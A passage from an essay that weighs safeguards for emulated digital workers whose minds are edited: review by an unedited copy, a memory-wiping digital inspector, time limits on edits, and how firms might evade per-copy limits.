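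An unedited copy may judge unfairly because it needs the income or because it cares little about what happened to the edited clerk, much as some people care little about their own distant future. One solution would be to pay the copy the same whatever it decides and tell it that it might be the next to receive the edit. It should also see the results of any tests of the edited clerk's enjoyment, since it can't remember how the edited life felt.

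An outside reviewer would not share the worker's financial interest. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a private computer, report any crime it found, and then discard its memories of the visit. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. It could look for crowding out and distress without revealing business secrets, but it would need the power to suspend an edit as well as report it. It might also interfere too much, because some of Hanson's contented workaholics would look alarming to a reviewer who assumed that nobody could happily work 12 hours a day.

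A time limit would work even if nobody noticed a problem. The edit would switch off after a fixed period, and the firm could renew it only if the worker agreed while unedited. A right to quit, by contrast, requires the worker to act to stop the edit. The firm should wait before asking, because sensitization or withdrawal could leave the worker wanting the edit just after it ended. If the worker still had strong urges after a long break, an unedited copy or an outside reviewer should decide instead.

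A limit on how long each worker could have the edit would be easy to evade, since a firm could delete the worker just before the deadline and start a fresh copy with the same edit. Regulators would have to limit the total time that all copies from one starting point spent with the edit. A copy that runs for only an hour would have no time for a break or a considered resignation, so before the firm created it, someone else would have to judge whether the edit was acceptable.
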